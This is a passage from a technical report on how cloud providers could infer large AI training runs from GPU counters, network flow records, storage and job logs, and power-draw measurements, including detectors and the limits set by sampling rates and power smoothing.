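| DCGM counters (NVIDIA) | 1 second by default, 0.1 second at the fastest | "Low" |
| Azure monitor (Jiang and colleagues) | Adjusts to the workload | Between −1.28% and 1.8% of training throughput |
| NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring agent | 1 minute by default | No figure published |

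Jiang and colleagues measured the Azure figures on 30 servers, training five kinds of model with and without the monitor. Some runs were faster with it on, so the differences look like ordinary variation. The monitor used at most 0.1% of each server's processor time and memory. They kept the load down partly by reading only some of the several hundred available counters, since many hardly changed from one workload to another or nearly duplicated each other. The monitor also kept doubling the interval between readings while a job's peak values held steady, and returned to the fastest rate when they changed.

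Collecting nine readings every second from each of 20,000 accelerators produces 1.4 trillion values in 90 days. Collecting them once a minute produces 23 billion, which helps explain why an operator might settle for the slower rate. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, also sampled once a minute during four weeks of production monitoring at RWTH Aachen, a German university, although their method allowed ten samples a second.

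Sampling once a minute loses more information from some counters than from others. An NVML utilization reading covers at most the last second, so the provider sees at most a sixtieth of each minute. The energy counter is cumulative, so two readings taken 90 days apart give the exact average power for the whole period, unless someone reloaded the driver in between, which resets the counter. Minute-by-minute data is therefore good enough for compute accounting but poor at showing individual training steps.

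Whether a provider can answer questions about past workloads depends on how long it keeps the readings. By default, NVIDIA's agent keeps them on the server for 24 hours and sends a copy to a central service every minute, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The central service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting (NVIDIA's *Settings*). If a regulator asked in December about a training run in March, the provider could answer from the central copy. If it had kept the readings only on the servers, it would have deleted them in April at the latest.

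### Kernel profilers

Developers who want to speed up their code use a more intrusive tool, the kernel profiler. It records what each kernel did, which DCGM cannot do, and often has to run the same kernel several times to collect all the measurements.

Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a proposal for monitoring AI workloads with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler, adds 1200 to 5300% to the running time. A 90-day training run would take about three to thirteen years, so no provider could leave the profiler on. Jiang and colleagues found that even a lighter use of NVIDIA's Nsight tools lengthened each ResNet50 training step by more than 50%. They add that profiling traces expose customers to privacy risks. Kernel profilers might suit a short inspection that the customer has agreed to.

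Developer tools can also interrupt ordinary monitoring. On some chips, they need the same hardware counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause DCGM while a developer uses a profiler. During the pause, the finer counters return blank values for the whole server. If a provider finds such a gap, the first explanation to consider is that the customer was debugging. Wassermann and colleagues collected similar counters through a newer part of NVML and saw no interference with either DCGM or the Nsight tools.

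### Evidence that providers collect these readings

In early 2024, Heim and colleagues found that only some providers collected these readings from inside the server. Their account rests partly on six interviews, so "some" could mean almost any share of the industry.

Published accounts from individual companies are more specific. Jiang and colleagues show that Microsoft was running a node-level monitor on Azure's A100 servers by 2022. They built it to follow the rule that a provider may not interfere with tenants' workloads or touch their data, and they say it logs no user-related data. CoreWeave tells customers that a dedicated team watches its entire fleet for signs of deterioration. It also offers them temperature, power and network readings from individual GPUs, and "the same visibility that we have". This is sales material and gives no sampling rate or retention period, but in it a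 large AI cloud company says directly that it holds such data.

NVIDIA now offers any data center operator an optional monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. It previewed the service in December 2025 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, 2025) and made it generally available at no charge in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). The operator installs an open-source agent, which can read a machine's state but not change it, and the agent sends the readings to a portal that NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA names two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, among the service's early users.

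NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that NVIDIA expects cloud providers to monitor machines they have rented out. Since version 1.3, providers have been able to set their own alerts on a tenant's resources, separate from the tenant's alerts. Version 1.4 gives providers an analysis of Xid error bursts, including whether a burst disrupted a job, and adds support for older chips such as the A100.

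The service is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that the software can locate a smuggled GPU only if its operator chooses to install it, and the same limit applies to checking workloads. Operators can also leave out the more detailed counters. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations omits them, so a provider that copied it could have a year of power readings but no record of tensor activity.

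## Network traffic, storage and job scheduling

Chip counters show how hard each accelerator worked, but they give only indirect evidence of which servers shared a job. Network records give more direct evidence, because servers training the same model have to exchange data at every training step. The provider also owns the switches, so it can collect these records without running software on the customer's machines.

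### What the equipment records

| Source | What it records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch port counters | Bytes and packets on each link, dropped packets, congestion marks | Jobs that share a link appear as one total |
| Flow records | Sender, receiver, start time, size and duration of each transfer | Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch |
| Network cards | Bytes through each port | The card sits in the customer's server |
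| Routers at the data center's edge | Traffic to and from the internet | Encryption usually hides the content |
| Storage servers | Reads and writes, by server and time | The purpose of a file may be unclear |
| Job scheduler | Start, end, node count and final state of each job | Customers may run their own scheduler |

A flow is a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver. Operators collect flow records by setting the switches to copy parts of the packets to a separate server. This copying puts almost no load on the customer's job.

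Some clusters carry different kinds of traffic on different networks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs with one network for traffic between GPU servers, a second for storage and a third for management. With this layout, a provider can tell gradients from file reads by which network carries them.

Port counters are harder to interpret. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied an 800-GPU cluster at SAKURA internet, a Japanese cloud company, while a single project had exclusive use of it. Even then, the study could not attribute the switch totals to individual jobs, because a six-node job had inflated the readings taken during a 32-node job. It also had no congestion counters for the period. Flow records avoid the attribution problem because each one identifies a sender and a receiver.

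### The volume of an all-reduce

The gradient that each copy of a model contributes to an all-reduce has one number per weight, so its size in bytes, M, is the number of weights times the bytes used for each number. If each of N workers sent its whole gradient to all the others, it would send (N − 1) × M bytes at every step. Training software often uses a method that sends less data, the ring all-reduce. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains this method in two phases.

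1. The software arranges the workers in a ring and cuts each gradient into N equal chunks. Each worker passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, every worker holds one chunk that is complete.
2. The complete chunks then travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every worker has all of them.

A worker sends one chunk of M/N bytes in each round, so

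bytes sent per worker = 2 × (N − 1) / N × M

With two workers this equals M, and with many workers it approaches 2M. Adding workers therefore hardly changes how much each one sends.

A model with 70 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, which use two bytes per weight, has a 140 GB gradient. If the developer trains 64 copies and splits each across 32 accelerators, for 2,048 in total, each accelerator holds 4.4 GB of the gradient. It combines this with the matching parts in the other 63 copies, which requires sending 2 × 63/64 × 4.4 ≈ 8.6 GB per step. A 400-gigabit-per-second (50 GB/s) network card can send that in 0.17 seconds. If a step takes ten seconds, the all-reduce keeps the link busy for less than 2% of the time.

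A provider could run this calculation backward to estimate the number of weights. If flow records show 32 rings of 64 accelerators, and each accelerator sends 8.6 GB per step, the whole gradient is about 140 GB. That means 70 billion weights if the gradients are 16-bit or 35 billion if they are 32-bit, and the traffic volume does not show which. Some software uses a tree instead of a ring. Avesani and colleagues calculate the same average volume per accelerator for both, but some accelerators in a tree send more than others, so a provider should use the average.

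Training moves far less data over the internet than between accelerators. In the same example, the 2,048 accelerators together send about 17.6 TB in one step. SAKURA internet designed its cluster to continue training a 70-billion-weight model on about 300 billion tokens, which take up about 1.2 TB at four bytes each. One step would therefore move roughly fifteen times as much data between accelerators as the developer needs to bring in for the entire run.

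### Bursts within a step

Gradients are only part of the traffic. When a developer places a model's layers on different nodes, the nodes pass intermediate results forward and gradients back, usually in several small batches per step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured this traffic in a model with 145 billion weights and found that, with m small batches, each GPU had 2m bursts per step. Half came in the forward pass and half in the backward pass, with computation between bursts. Developers can also split the calculations inside a layer, but the chips must then synchronize several times per layer, so developers usually keep this traffic within one server, where it doesn't cross the network switches.

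The gradient exchange can be a small part of a training job's communication time. Konishi and colleagues profiled one GPU during a test that trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 256 GPUs. Communication took about 16% of each step. Transfers between groups of layers took 91% of the communication time, and the all-reduce that exchanges gradients took under 4%. A provider that looked only for one large burst at the end of each step could have missed this job. Because 72% of the communication overlapped with computation, the chips paused for less time than the network traffic would suggest.

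Even so, training traffic is unlike that of most cloud customers. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, which describes a network Alibaba designed for training language models, ordinary cloud computing produces millions of small flows, while a training server produces a few periodic bursts of up to 400 gigabits per second. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) adds that ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in bulk but random in detail, while training traffic is predictable in both.

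This regularity seems to hold for mixture-of-experts models, which also send data between the accelerators that hold their different parts. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found in simulations that network flows were stable over 99% of the time with ordinary models and about 97.5% of the time with mixture-of-experts models. The figure for recorded real traffic was 98.8%.

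To see bursts in network traffic, a provider needs finer-grained data than many operators keep. Konishi and colleagues took readings every 60 seconds. The highest average they found on one port was 22.6 GB per second in both directions combined, on a link rated at 100 GB per second, and they warn that such averages may understate short peaks. Flow records preserve the timing of bursts because they include each transfer's start time.

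### Finding a job from its flows

Researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which uses flow records to find the training jobs on a platform whose customers do not disclose their settings. They wanted to help engineers diagnose slow jobs, but the same steps would help a provider work out how large a customer's runs are.

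The system starts by treating every GPU as its own group, then merges the groups of any two GPUs connected by a flow. Traffic inside a server is invisible to the switches, so the GPUs of one job may still be in several groups, for example one with the first GPU of every server and another with the second. The system therefore merges groups that cover exactly the same servers. It found 19 training jobs in one minute of flow records from an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the teams running them.

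It then separates the steps by timing, since the gaps between flows within a step are much shorter than the gaps between steps. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified which pairs of GPUs were exchanging gradients and which were passing results between layers. For another job of that size, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the one recorded by a profiler inside the job.

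*Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes providers as lacking information about customers' communication patterns and proposes that customers share it. The Huawei Cloud results suggest that providers can recover much of it themselves if they keep flow records. However, Jiang, Ren and colleagues tested the system on clusters that were running training jobs. The grouping step assumes that the GPUs it finds working together are training, so the tests don't show how often it would mistake inference for training.

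Grouping can still lower the upper limit on a customer's largest run, as separate clusters do. If flow records for all 90 days showed that the customer with 20,000 H100s ran four groups of 5,000 that never exchanged data, the limit for any one run would fall from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to 3.9 × 10^25. One minute of records would not be enough, because the groups might exchange data only occasionally or the customer might rearrange them later.

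### Checkpoints and restarts

An unusually detailed record of storage traffic during pre-training comes from Lablup's cluster, where developers trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights, on 60 of the 63 servers. Over 55 days, the storage system received 523 bursts of checkpoint writes. During the main phase they came about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes, and GPU utilization dipped each time. Lablup estimates that each save took between 18 and 32 seconds. In 88% of the 406 bursts it examined closely, at least 50 servers were writing at once.

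The interval also changed with the phase of training. It grew to 3.3 hours when the developers lengthened the text sequences from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, and fell to 1.4 hours when they moved to 100,000 tokens. A provider could have dated both changes from storage logs, though it would not have known why they happened.

A provider can roughly estimate a model's size from the size of its checkpoints. The servers wrote about 1,295 GB per checkpoint. Training software commonly saves each weight along with two running averages, and at four bytes per value that makes 12 bytes per weight. Dividing by 12 gives about 108 billion weights, close to the true 102 billion. But the provider would have to guess what the file contained, and if it held only 16-bit weights, the same size would imply almost 650 billion of them.

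Storage traffic was close to zero between checkpoints. At startup, each server loaded about 200 GB into memory over roughly 25 minutes and then read its training data from there. The cluster read about 230 GB per second in total during this loading, so the start of a job stood out.

Restarts repeat that pattern, because one failed server stops the whole job. In this cluster, runs ended abnormally 23 times, on average once every 56 hours of training. Automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart, and a successful restart took about half an hour to load the last checkpoint and the data. A provider would see 60 servers at the same time stop exchanging traffic, read heavily from storage and then resume their regular exchanges.

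Larger training runs fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's report that its training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At that scale, a provider would have several chances a day to see which servers stop and start together.

### Job records

A synchronous job cannot begin until all its nodes are ready. Schedulers therefore use gang scheduling, in which they either assign all of a job's nodes at once or keep the job waiting. In the job records, a training run appears as a large block of nodes with one start time and one end time.

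Konishi and colleagues published such records from a project that trained two existing models of about 70 billion weights on Japanese medical text between December 2024 and March 2025.

| Job size | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 nodes or fewer, including single-node jobs | 86.4% | 4.6% |
| 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

A provider looking for large runs on this cluster could have ignored almost 97% of the jobs. The large jobs also ran longer and had higher GPU utilization. Median utilization was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, against about 20% for jobs on one or two nodes, and 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 nodes lasted more than a week. As the project moved from further pre-training to fine-tuning, the developers submitted more jobs of 3 to 16 nodes.

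A job's final state does not reliably show whether the job was useful. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often set a high maximum number of steps and cancel the run once the model stops improving. A provider that treated cancelled jobs as abandoned would therefore have overlooked most of the training.

One run can also appear as many jobs. Lablup counted 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days, although the cluster was mainly training one model. A provider that totals operations per job may report dozens of small runs instead of one large one. It can correct this by linking jobs that use nearly the same nodes and begin by reading an earlier job's checkpoint. Lablup's operators also used single-node sessions to keep suspect servers out of the main job, so some small jobs in the records did not represent real work.

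Microsoft, Google and Alibaba published studies of their own clusters in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and some of the data is public. Heim and colleagues suggest using it to develop classifiers, but all three studies are older than the training runs that current laws cover. Konishi and colleagues found the same split between many small jobs and a few dominant ones that the 2019 study had reported. The newer clusters are small. In 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, Lablup's 480 training GPUs could have performed about 5 × 10^24 operations in 55 days, and SAKURA internet's 800 GPUs about 6 × 10^24 in 90 days. Both totals are below the EU threshold of 10^25.

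### Inference traffic

| | Training one large model | Serving a chatbot with one copy per server |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between servers | All the servers in the job, with stable partners | Very few |
| Timing | Shared bursts at every step | Follows users through the day |
| Internet | Very little during the run | Steady requests and answers |
| Storage | Heavy writes at regular intervals | Each copy reads the weights once, with few large writes |
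| Failure of one server | The whole job stops | Other copies take over its users |
| Starts and stops | All nodes together | Copies come and go with demand |

Internet traffic is the least reliable of these differences if a provider measures it in bytes. A token of English text is about four characters long, so a server that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends about 40 kilobytes of text per second. Even if the formatting around each token made this fifty times larger, the server would send only 2 MB per second, while its eight network cards can send 400 GB per second. A text chatbot and a training run may therefore both send little traffic out of the data center. The number of separate connections, and whether they rise and fall with the time of day, should be more useful than the volume.

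Even those signs appear only when a model is serving users. A company can run a trained model over a large set of documents overnight without any outside requests, so a lack of internet connections does not prove that a workload is training.

### Modern serving

The one-copy-per-server pattern holds only for models that fit on one server. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory, so a copy needs at least two such servers, which must exchange data for every token. A server with eight B200s has about 1,500 GB and can hold the whole model. The same chatbot can therefore produce heavy traffic between servers on H100s and little on B200s.

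Traffic between chips during inference can include all-reduces, because splitting a layer's arithmetic across several chips requires combining the partial results, as in training. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic between their parts in both cases. Within one copy of the model, a fixed set of chips exchanges data in a regular rhythm, much as in training. But inference has no gradients, so the messages are much smaller, and the group is only as large as one copy of the model.

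Third, some operators now process prompts on one set of servers and generate answers on another. After processing a prompt, the first server has to send its stored results for every token to the second. Llama 3.1 70B in 16-bit numbers stores 4,096 bytes per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.33 MB per token in total. A 10,000-token prompt therefore requires a 3.3 GB transfer, not far below the 4.4 GB of gradient that each accelerator holds in the training example.

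This arrangement would probably confuse a provider that relied on grouping alone. If any prompt server can send work to any generation server, a minute of flows could connect the entire fleet, and the Huawei Cloud method would return one group of thousands of accelerators. The provider would then have to look at the direction and timing of the transfers. Serving transfers run from prompt servers to generation servers, vary in size with prompt length and start whenever a prompt is ready. In training, thousands of accelerators send similar amounts in both directions at nearly the same moment, and the power readings should follow the same rhythm.

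Regular checkpoint writes are harder to explain as serving, because serving a finished model does not change its weights. Developers would also find it hard to do without them during training. Meta's run on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted every three hours on average, and without checkpoints it would have lost all its progress each time.

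## Power draw at the server, rack and building

An all-reduce appears in network records as a burst of traffic and in power draw as a dip. A meter on the electricity supply can record these dips without any software on the customer's machines. Providers already have power meters to avoid overloading their circuits, but most are too slow to record the dips.

### Why thousands of chips rise and fall together

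An accelerator's power draw can fall from near its rated level during computation almost to its idle level while it waits for an all-reduce. In a synchronous job, all the accelerators dip at nearly the same moment. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded this cycle on racks of H100 servers during a large training job (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Most of the fluctuation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

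Suppose a customer trains one model on 20,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, and each chip's draw falls by 30% (210 watts) during communication. The total draw then falls by 4.2 megawatts. If the customer instead uses the chips for a chatbot, with one copy of the model on each eight-chip server, each server's draw might also vary by 30% (1.68 kilowatts), but the servers vary at different times, so their swings mostly cancel. The total variation grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so 2,500 servers produce about 50 × 1.68 = 84 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the training swing.

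Meta's report on Llama 3.1, quoted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), described sudden changes in power draw of tens of megawatts across the data center. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, the run's 16,384 H100s could draw only about 21 megawatts, so the reported changes probably include the whole job starting or stopping.

### Measurements on servers

In *POLCA*, an early study of this difference from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) ran language models on two servers with eight A100s each, one for training and one for inference, and read the chips' power every tenth of a second. Two of the three models they trained pushed the chips past their rated power at the peak of each step. During inference, power spiked at the start of each request, usually for less than a second, while the model processed the prompt, then settled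 at a lower, steady level while the model generated its answer. Servers handling different requests did not spike together.

In Azure's production clusters, training peaked at about 90% of its allocated power capacity and inference at about 80%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites updated figures from the same line of research, with about 3% of capacity unused in training clusters and 21% in inference clusters. A provider could treat a very small unused margin as a hint of training, but the margin also depends on how much power the provider allocated.

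Power is a poor measure of how many operations a customer performed. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) describes training an image classifier and a 13-billion-weight language model on a server with eight H100s. The server peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated 10.2, even with the GPUs almost fully utilized. Training the classifier in batches of 4,096 images instead of 512 took a quarter of the total energy.

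The operator's settings also change the ratio of operations to power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta manages power for about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. In Meta's simulations, lowering the power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts per chip reduced training speed by only 5%. A provider that estimated operations from power draw without knowing the limit would therefore get the wrong total.

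### A probe on the supply cable

The most detailed measurements come from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe, a coil that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models, each running inference and three types of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

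They then trained a classifier that first decides whether a trace comes from AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Since 510 of the 930 traces were training, a classifier that labeled every trace as training would have scored 55%. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 samples a second.

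The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes before it. A single chip has no other nodes to exchange gradients with, so the probe did not rely on the communication pauses that make a whole cluster's power draw dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested still detected at least 99% of the traces for three kinds and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the weight update raised the rate for the fourth kind to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. It is unknown whether the classifier would work on other chips, and a provider would have to attach a probe to every accelerator it wanted to check.

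Another approach is to record how the customer's declared work draws power and flag anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model with 168 million weights. The detector learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden in a day of declared inference, typically within three seconds.

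The result depends on good reference recordings. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recording that taught the detector what was normal but included it in the one that set the alarm level. This raised the alarm level so far that the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Running a known training job as a check exposed the fault. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. The working detector raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is too few to establish a rate, but the same rate on each of 20,000 accelerators would mean over 2,000 an hour.

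### Following the rhythm at a building's meter

A building has far fewer supply cables than accelerators, so metering the cables would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether those meters could still be used to detect a large training run. They had no recordings from a real data center, so every power trace they tested was simulated.

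Their model of training alternates between high power during computation and about 30% less during communication, with computation taking up 55–80% of each step. The length of step i is

Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ × gᵢ × (1 + ξᵢ))

Here f₀ is the run's base rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second, and ξᵢ is a random variation of about 10% from one step to the next. The factor gᵢ stays near 1 but drifts slowly, because overheated chips or congested links can slow a real job for seconds to hours. The step rate therefore changes over time, and a test that expects a fixed frequency can miss it.

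In the simulated building, one large training run makes up 90% of the AI load, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The comparison building has the same small jobs, with declared inference in place of the large run. The inference power draw varies irregularly as the model generates tokens, with short pulses when prompts arrive. Kimpson and colleagues made these variations large so that inference would be hard to distinguish from training.

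The detector is a tracker of a kind that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists adapted to search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It scores each frequency by the logarithm of its strength relative to the median for that frame. A steady rhythm gets a high score, and noise spread across the whole range does not.
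4. It finds the path through the frames that collects the highest total score, deducting one point for each frequency step the path moves between frames.

The final score is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where kⱼ is the frequency the path occupies in frame j and L is the score from the third step. In training, one path can stay on the rhythm as it drifts. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, and the deductions use up most of what a path gains by following it. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

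Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference buildings would trigger it. The tracker caught every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest wander they tried. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98% when the rhythm did not wander, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. They ran 200 traces of each type, so the 1% false-alarm rate rests on only two traces.

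A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data center, since a day has 288 such windows. For longer observation, Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

They also simulated eight strategies for hiding a run. The strongest escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the running test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In experiments with a 30-million-weight model, strategies this strong needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same loss, though retuning reduced the lower figure to 81%. If the 93% figure held for large models, a run that normally took 10^26 operations would need 1.9 × 10^26, and the customer would stand out more in the billing records.

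These results need testing on real buildings. The training model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recordings. They plan a study with real multi-GPU training. Other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the tracker, so an alarm does not prove that a model is being trained.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed an outside inspector who does not trust the data center's operator. A cloud provider checking a customer is better placed, because it controls the meters and knows which racks each customer rents. It could add up the readings from one customer's racks instead of separating several customers' jobs in the reading from the building's main supply.

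### How fast the meter must be

In the simulations, the tracker needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with 20 readings a second that were each averaged over a full second. If the meter filters out faster variations before taking readings, the tracker needs about 3.4 readings a second.

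Averaging weakens the signal because a long window covers both the high and low parts of the cycle. If the rhythm has frequency f and the meter averages over τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

With one step per second and a one-second window, this is exactly zero because every reading covers one complete cycle. The table below uses a frequency of 0.9 Hz.

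| Reading | Averaging window | Interval between readings | Share of the swing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest meter that worked in the simulations | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| Meta's rack power supplies | 1 second | A few seconds | 11% |
| Meta's power-capping system | 7 seconds | 1 second | 4% |
| One-minute log | 60 seconds | 1 minute | Under 0.6% |

A one-minute log would reduce the 4.2-megawatt swing in the earlier example to at most 25 kilowatts, about 0.1% of the roughly 21-megawatt load. Ordinary changes in load would easily hide a variation that small. Readings a minute apart also cannot show any cycle shorter than two minutes, which is just as serious a problem.

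Meta's figures come from Ardestani and colleagues and are among the few published details of how large operators meter their racks. A chip in each rack's power supply passes on a measurement every tenth of a second. A processor averages these over one second, and Meta's monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. The supplies therefore measure fast enough for the tracker, but the logs lose the detail. A provider might be able to keep it by recording the measurements before the supply averages them.

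The power supplies also overstate consumption. Meta corrects for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches readings from more accurate sensors on the panels that feed several racks. This helps estimate total energy but removes any remaining rhythm in the readings.

The accelerators' own power readings would also be frequent enough at their highest rate, but the provider would have to synchronize the clocks of thousands of chips to add the readings up. One meter on the shared supply measures the total directly.

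A one-minute log can still show a large job starting, stopping or restarting after a failure.

### Equipment that smooths the swings

Grid operators dislike these swings because a load that varies at the natural frequency of a generator shaft or long transmission line can make it oscillate. Choukse and colleagues mention a faulty power plant in Florida that caused oscillations of about 200 megawatts in January 2019, which stopped only when the plant went out of service. They warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could be much bigger. Power plants also need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden change in demand, according to NVIDIA.

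Operators can reduce the swings in several ways:

- They can run filler calculations while the chips wait. Choukse and colleagues built software that did this with less than a 5% slowdown. Cloud providers would need the customer's cooperation to use it, because large providers usually give customers direct control of the GPUs.
- They can set a minimum power level on the chip itself. On the GB200, the provider can do this through the separate management connection. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor of 90% of rated power on their training recording, energy use rose by 10.5%.
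- They can install energy storage in the rack, which charges when the chips pause and discharges when they work. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10-kilowatt prototype with $3,500 of parts. It requires no changes to the customer's software.

Smoothing can remove the signal. Ardestani and colleagues report that when Meta ran filler calculations continuously on a large training cluster, the pulses from training disappeared and performance fell by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues found that the GB200's power floor smooths less thoroughly, because the chip's power draw can still vary by at least 20% of its rated power.

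Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that partly smooths the power draw between the chips and the meter. Removing half the swing near the training rhythm reduced detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced it to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which would leave no rhythm to detect at the meter. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm as training.

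The best remaining evidence depends on the type of power smoothing. The entries below are inferences from how each method works, because nobody appears to have compared the methods directly.

| Method | Building power | Chip's own power reading | Tensor activity | Network bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack storage | Flattened | Still varies | Still varies | Unchanged |
| Minimum power level | Partly flattened | Partly flattened | Probably still varies | Unchanged |
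| Filler calculations | Flattened | Flattened | Higher during pauses | Unchanged |

Filler work can also distort estimates of how much computing went into a model. Meta's filler software runs on the tensor cores, so the counters would record its work as matrix multiplication, which would raise the upper limit calculated from them.

A provider therefore cannot take a flat power reading as evidence that a large customer is not training without first checking whether either of them has turned smoothing on. Providers may also install better meters because of the grid problem. Choukse and colleagues recommend that operators continuously monitor power across the data center and analyze its frequencies in real time, to catch dangerous oscillations that smoothing misses. A provider that did this would have readings fast enough to follow a training rhythm wherever it measured power.

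## How much the provider sees in managed platforms, virtual machines, bare metal and colocation

Chip counters, flow records and power readings come from different parts of a data center, and which parts the provider controls depends on the type of rental. On a managed platform, the provider runs most of the software and the customer submits jobs. A customer who rents virtual machines or bare metal runs its own operating system on the provider's hardware. In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents only space, power and cooling from the building's operator.

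| Who usually controls | Managed platform | Virtual machine | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Provider | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Operating system | Provider | Customer, on top of the provider's hypervisor | Customer | Customer |
| Accelerator driver | Provider | Customer, if it rents whole accelerators | Customer | Customer |
| Management chip | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |
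| Network switches | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Power to the racks | Provider | Provider | Provider | Building operator |

One company may sell several of these services. CoreWeave closely manages some customers' servers and lets other customers run their own software, so comparing the two services shows what a provider can no longer see when it gives up control.

### Managed platforms

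CoreWeave built its managed service on Kubernetes, software that starts programs on many servers and restarts them when they fail. The customer packs each program and the libraries it needs into a container and states how many accelerators the program requires. Many AI developers prefer Slurm, a scheduler common on academic supercomputers, so CoreWeave also runs Slurm in a product called SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes).

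CoreWeave's bare-metal service has no hypervisor, and the company argues on a sales page, *Bare Metal Servers*, that virtualization "hinders observability". CoreWeave controls the operating system, which gives it access to the readings. According to *Node lifecycle*, the servers store nothing locally and fetch their boot image and settings from CoreWeave's management cluster each time they power on. NVIDIA's DCGM, which reads the finer chip counters, comes pre-installed on every server, and CoreWeave runs the platform that stores the readings (*Hardware observability*). Customers do not have to switch anything on. While their jobs run, CoreWeave collects both in-band and out-of-band readings and watches the logs for anomalies.

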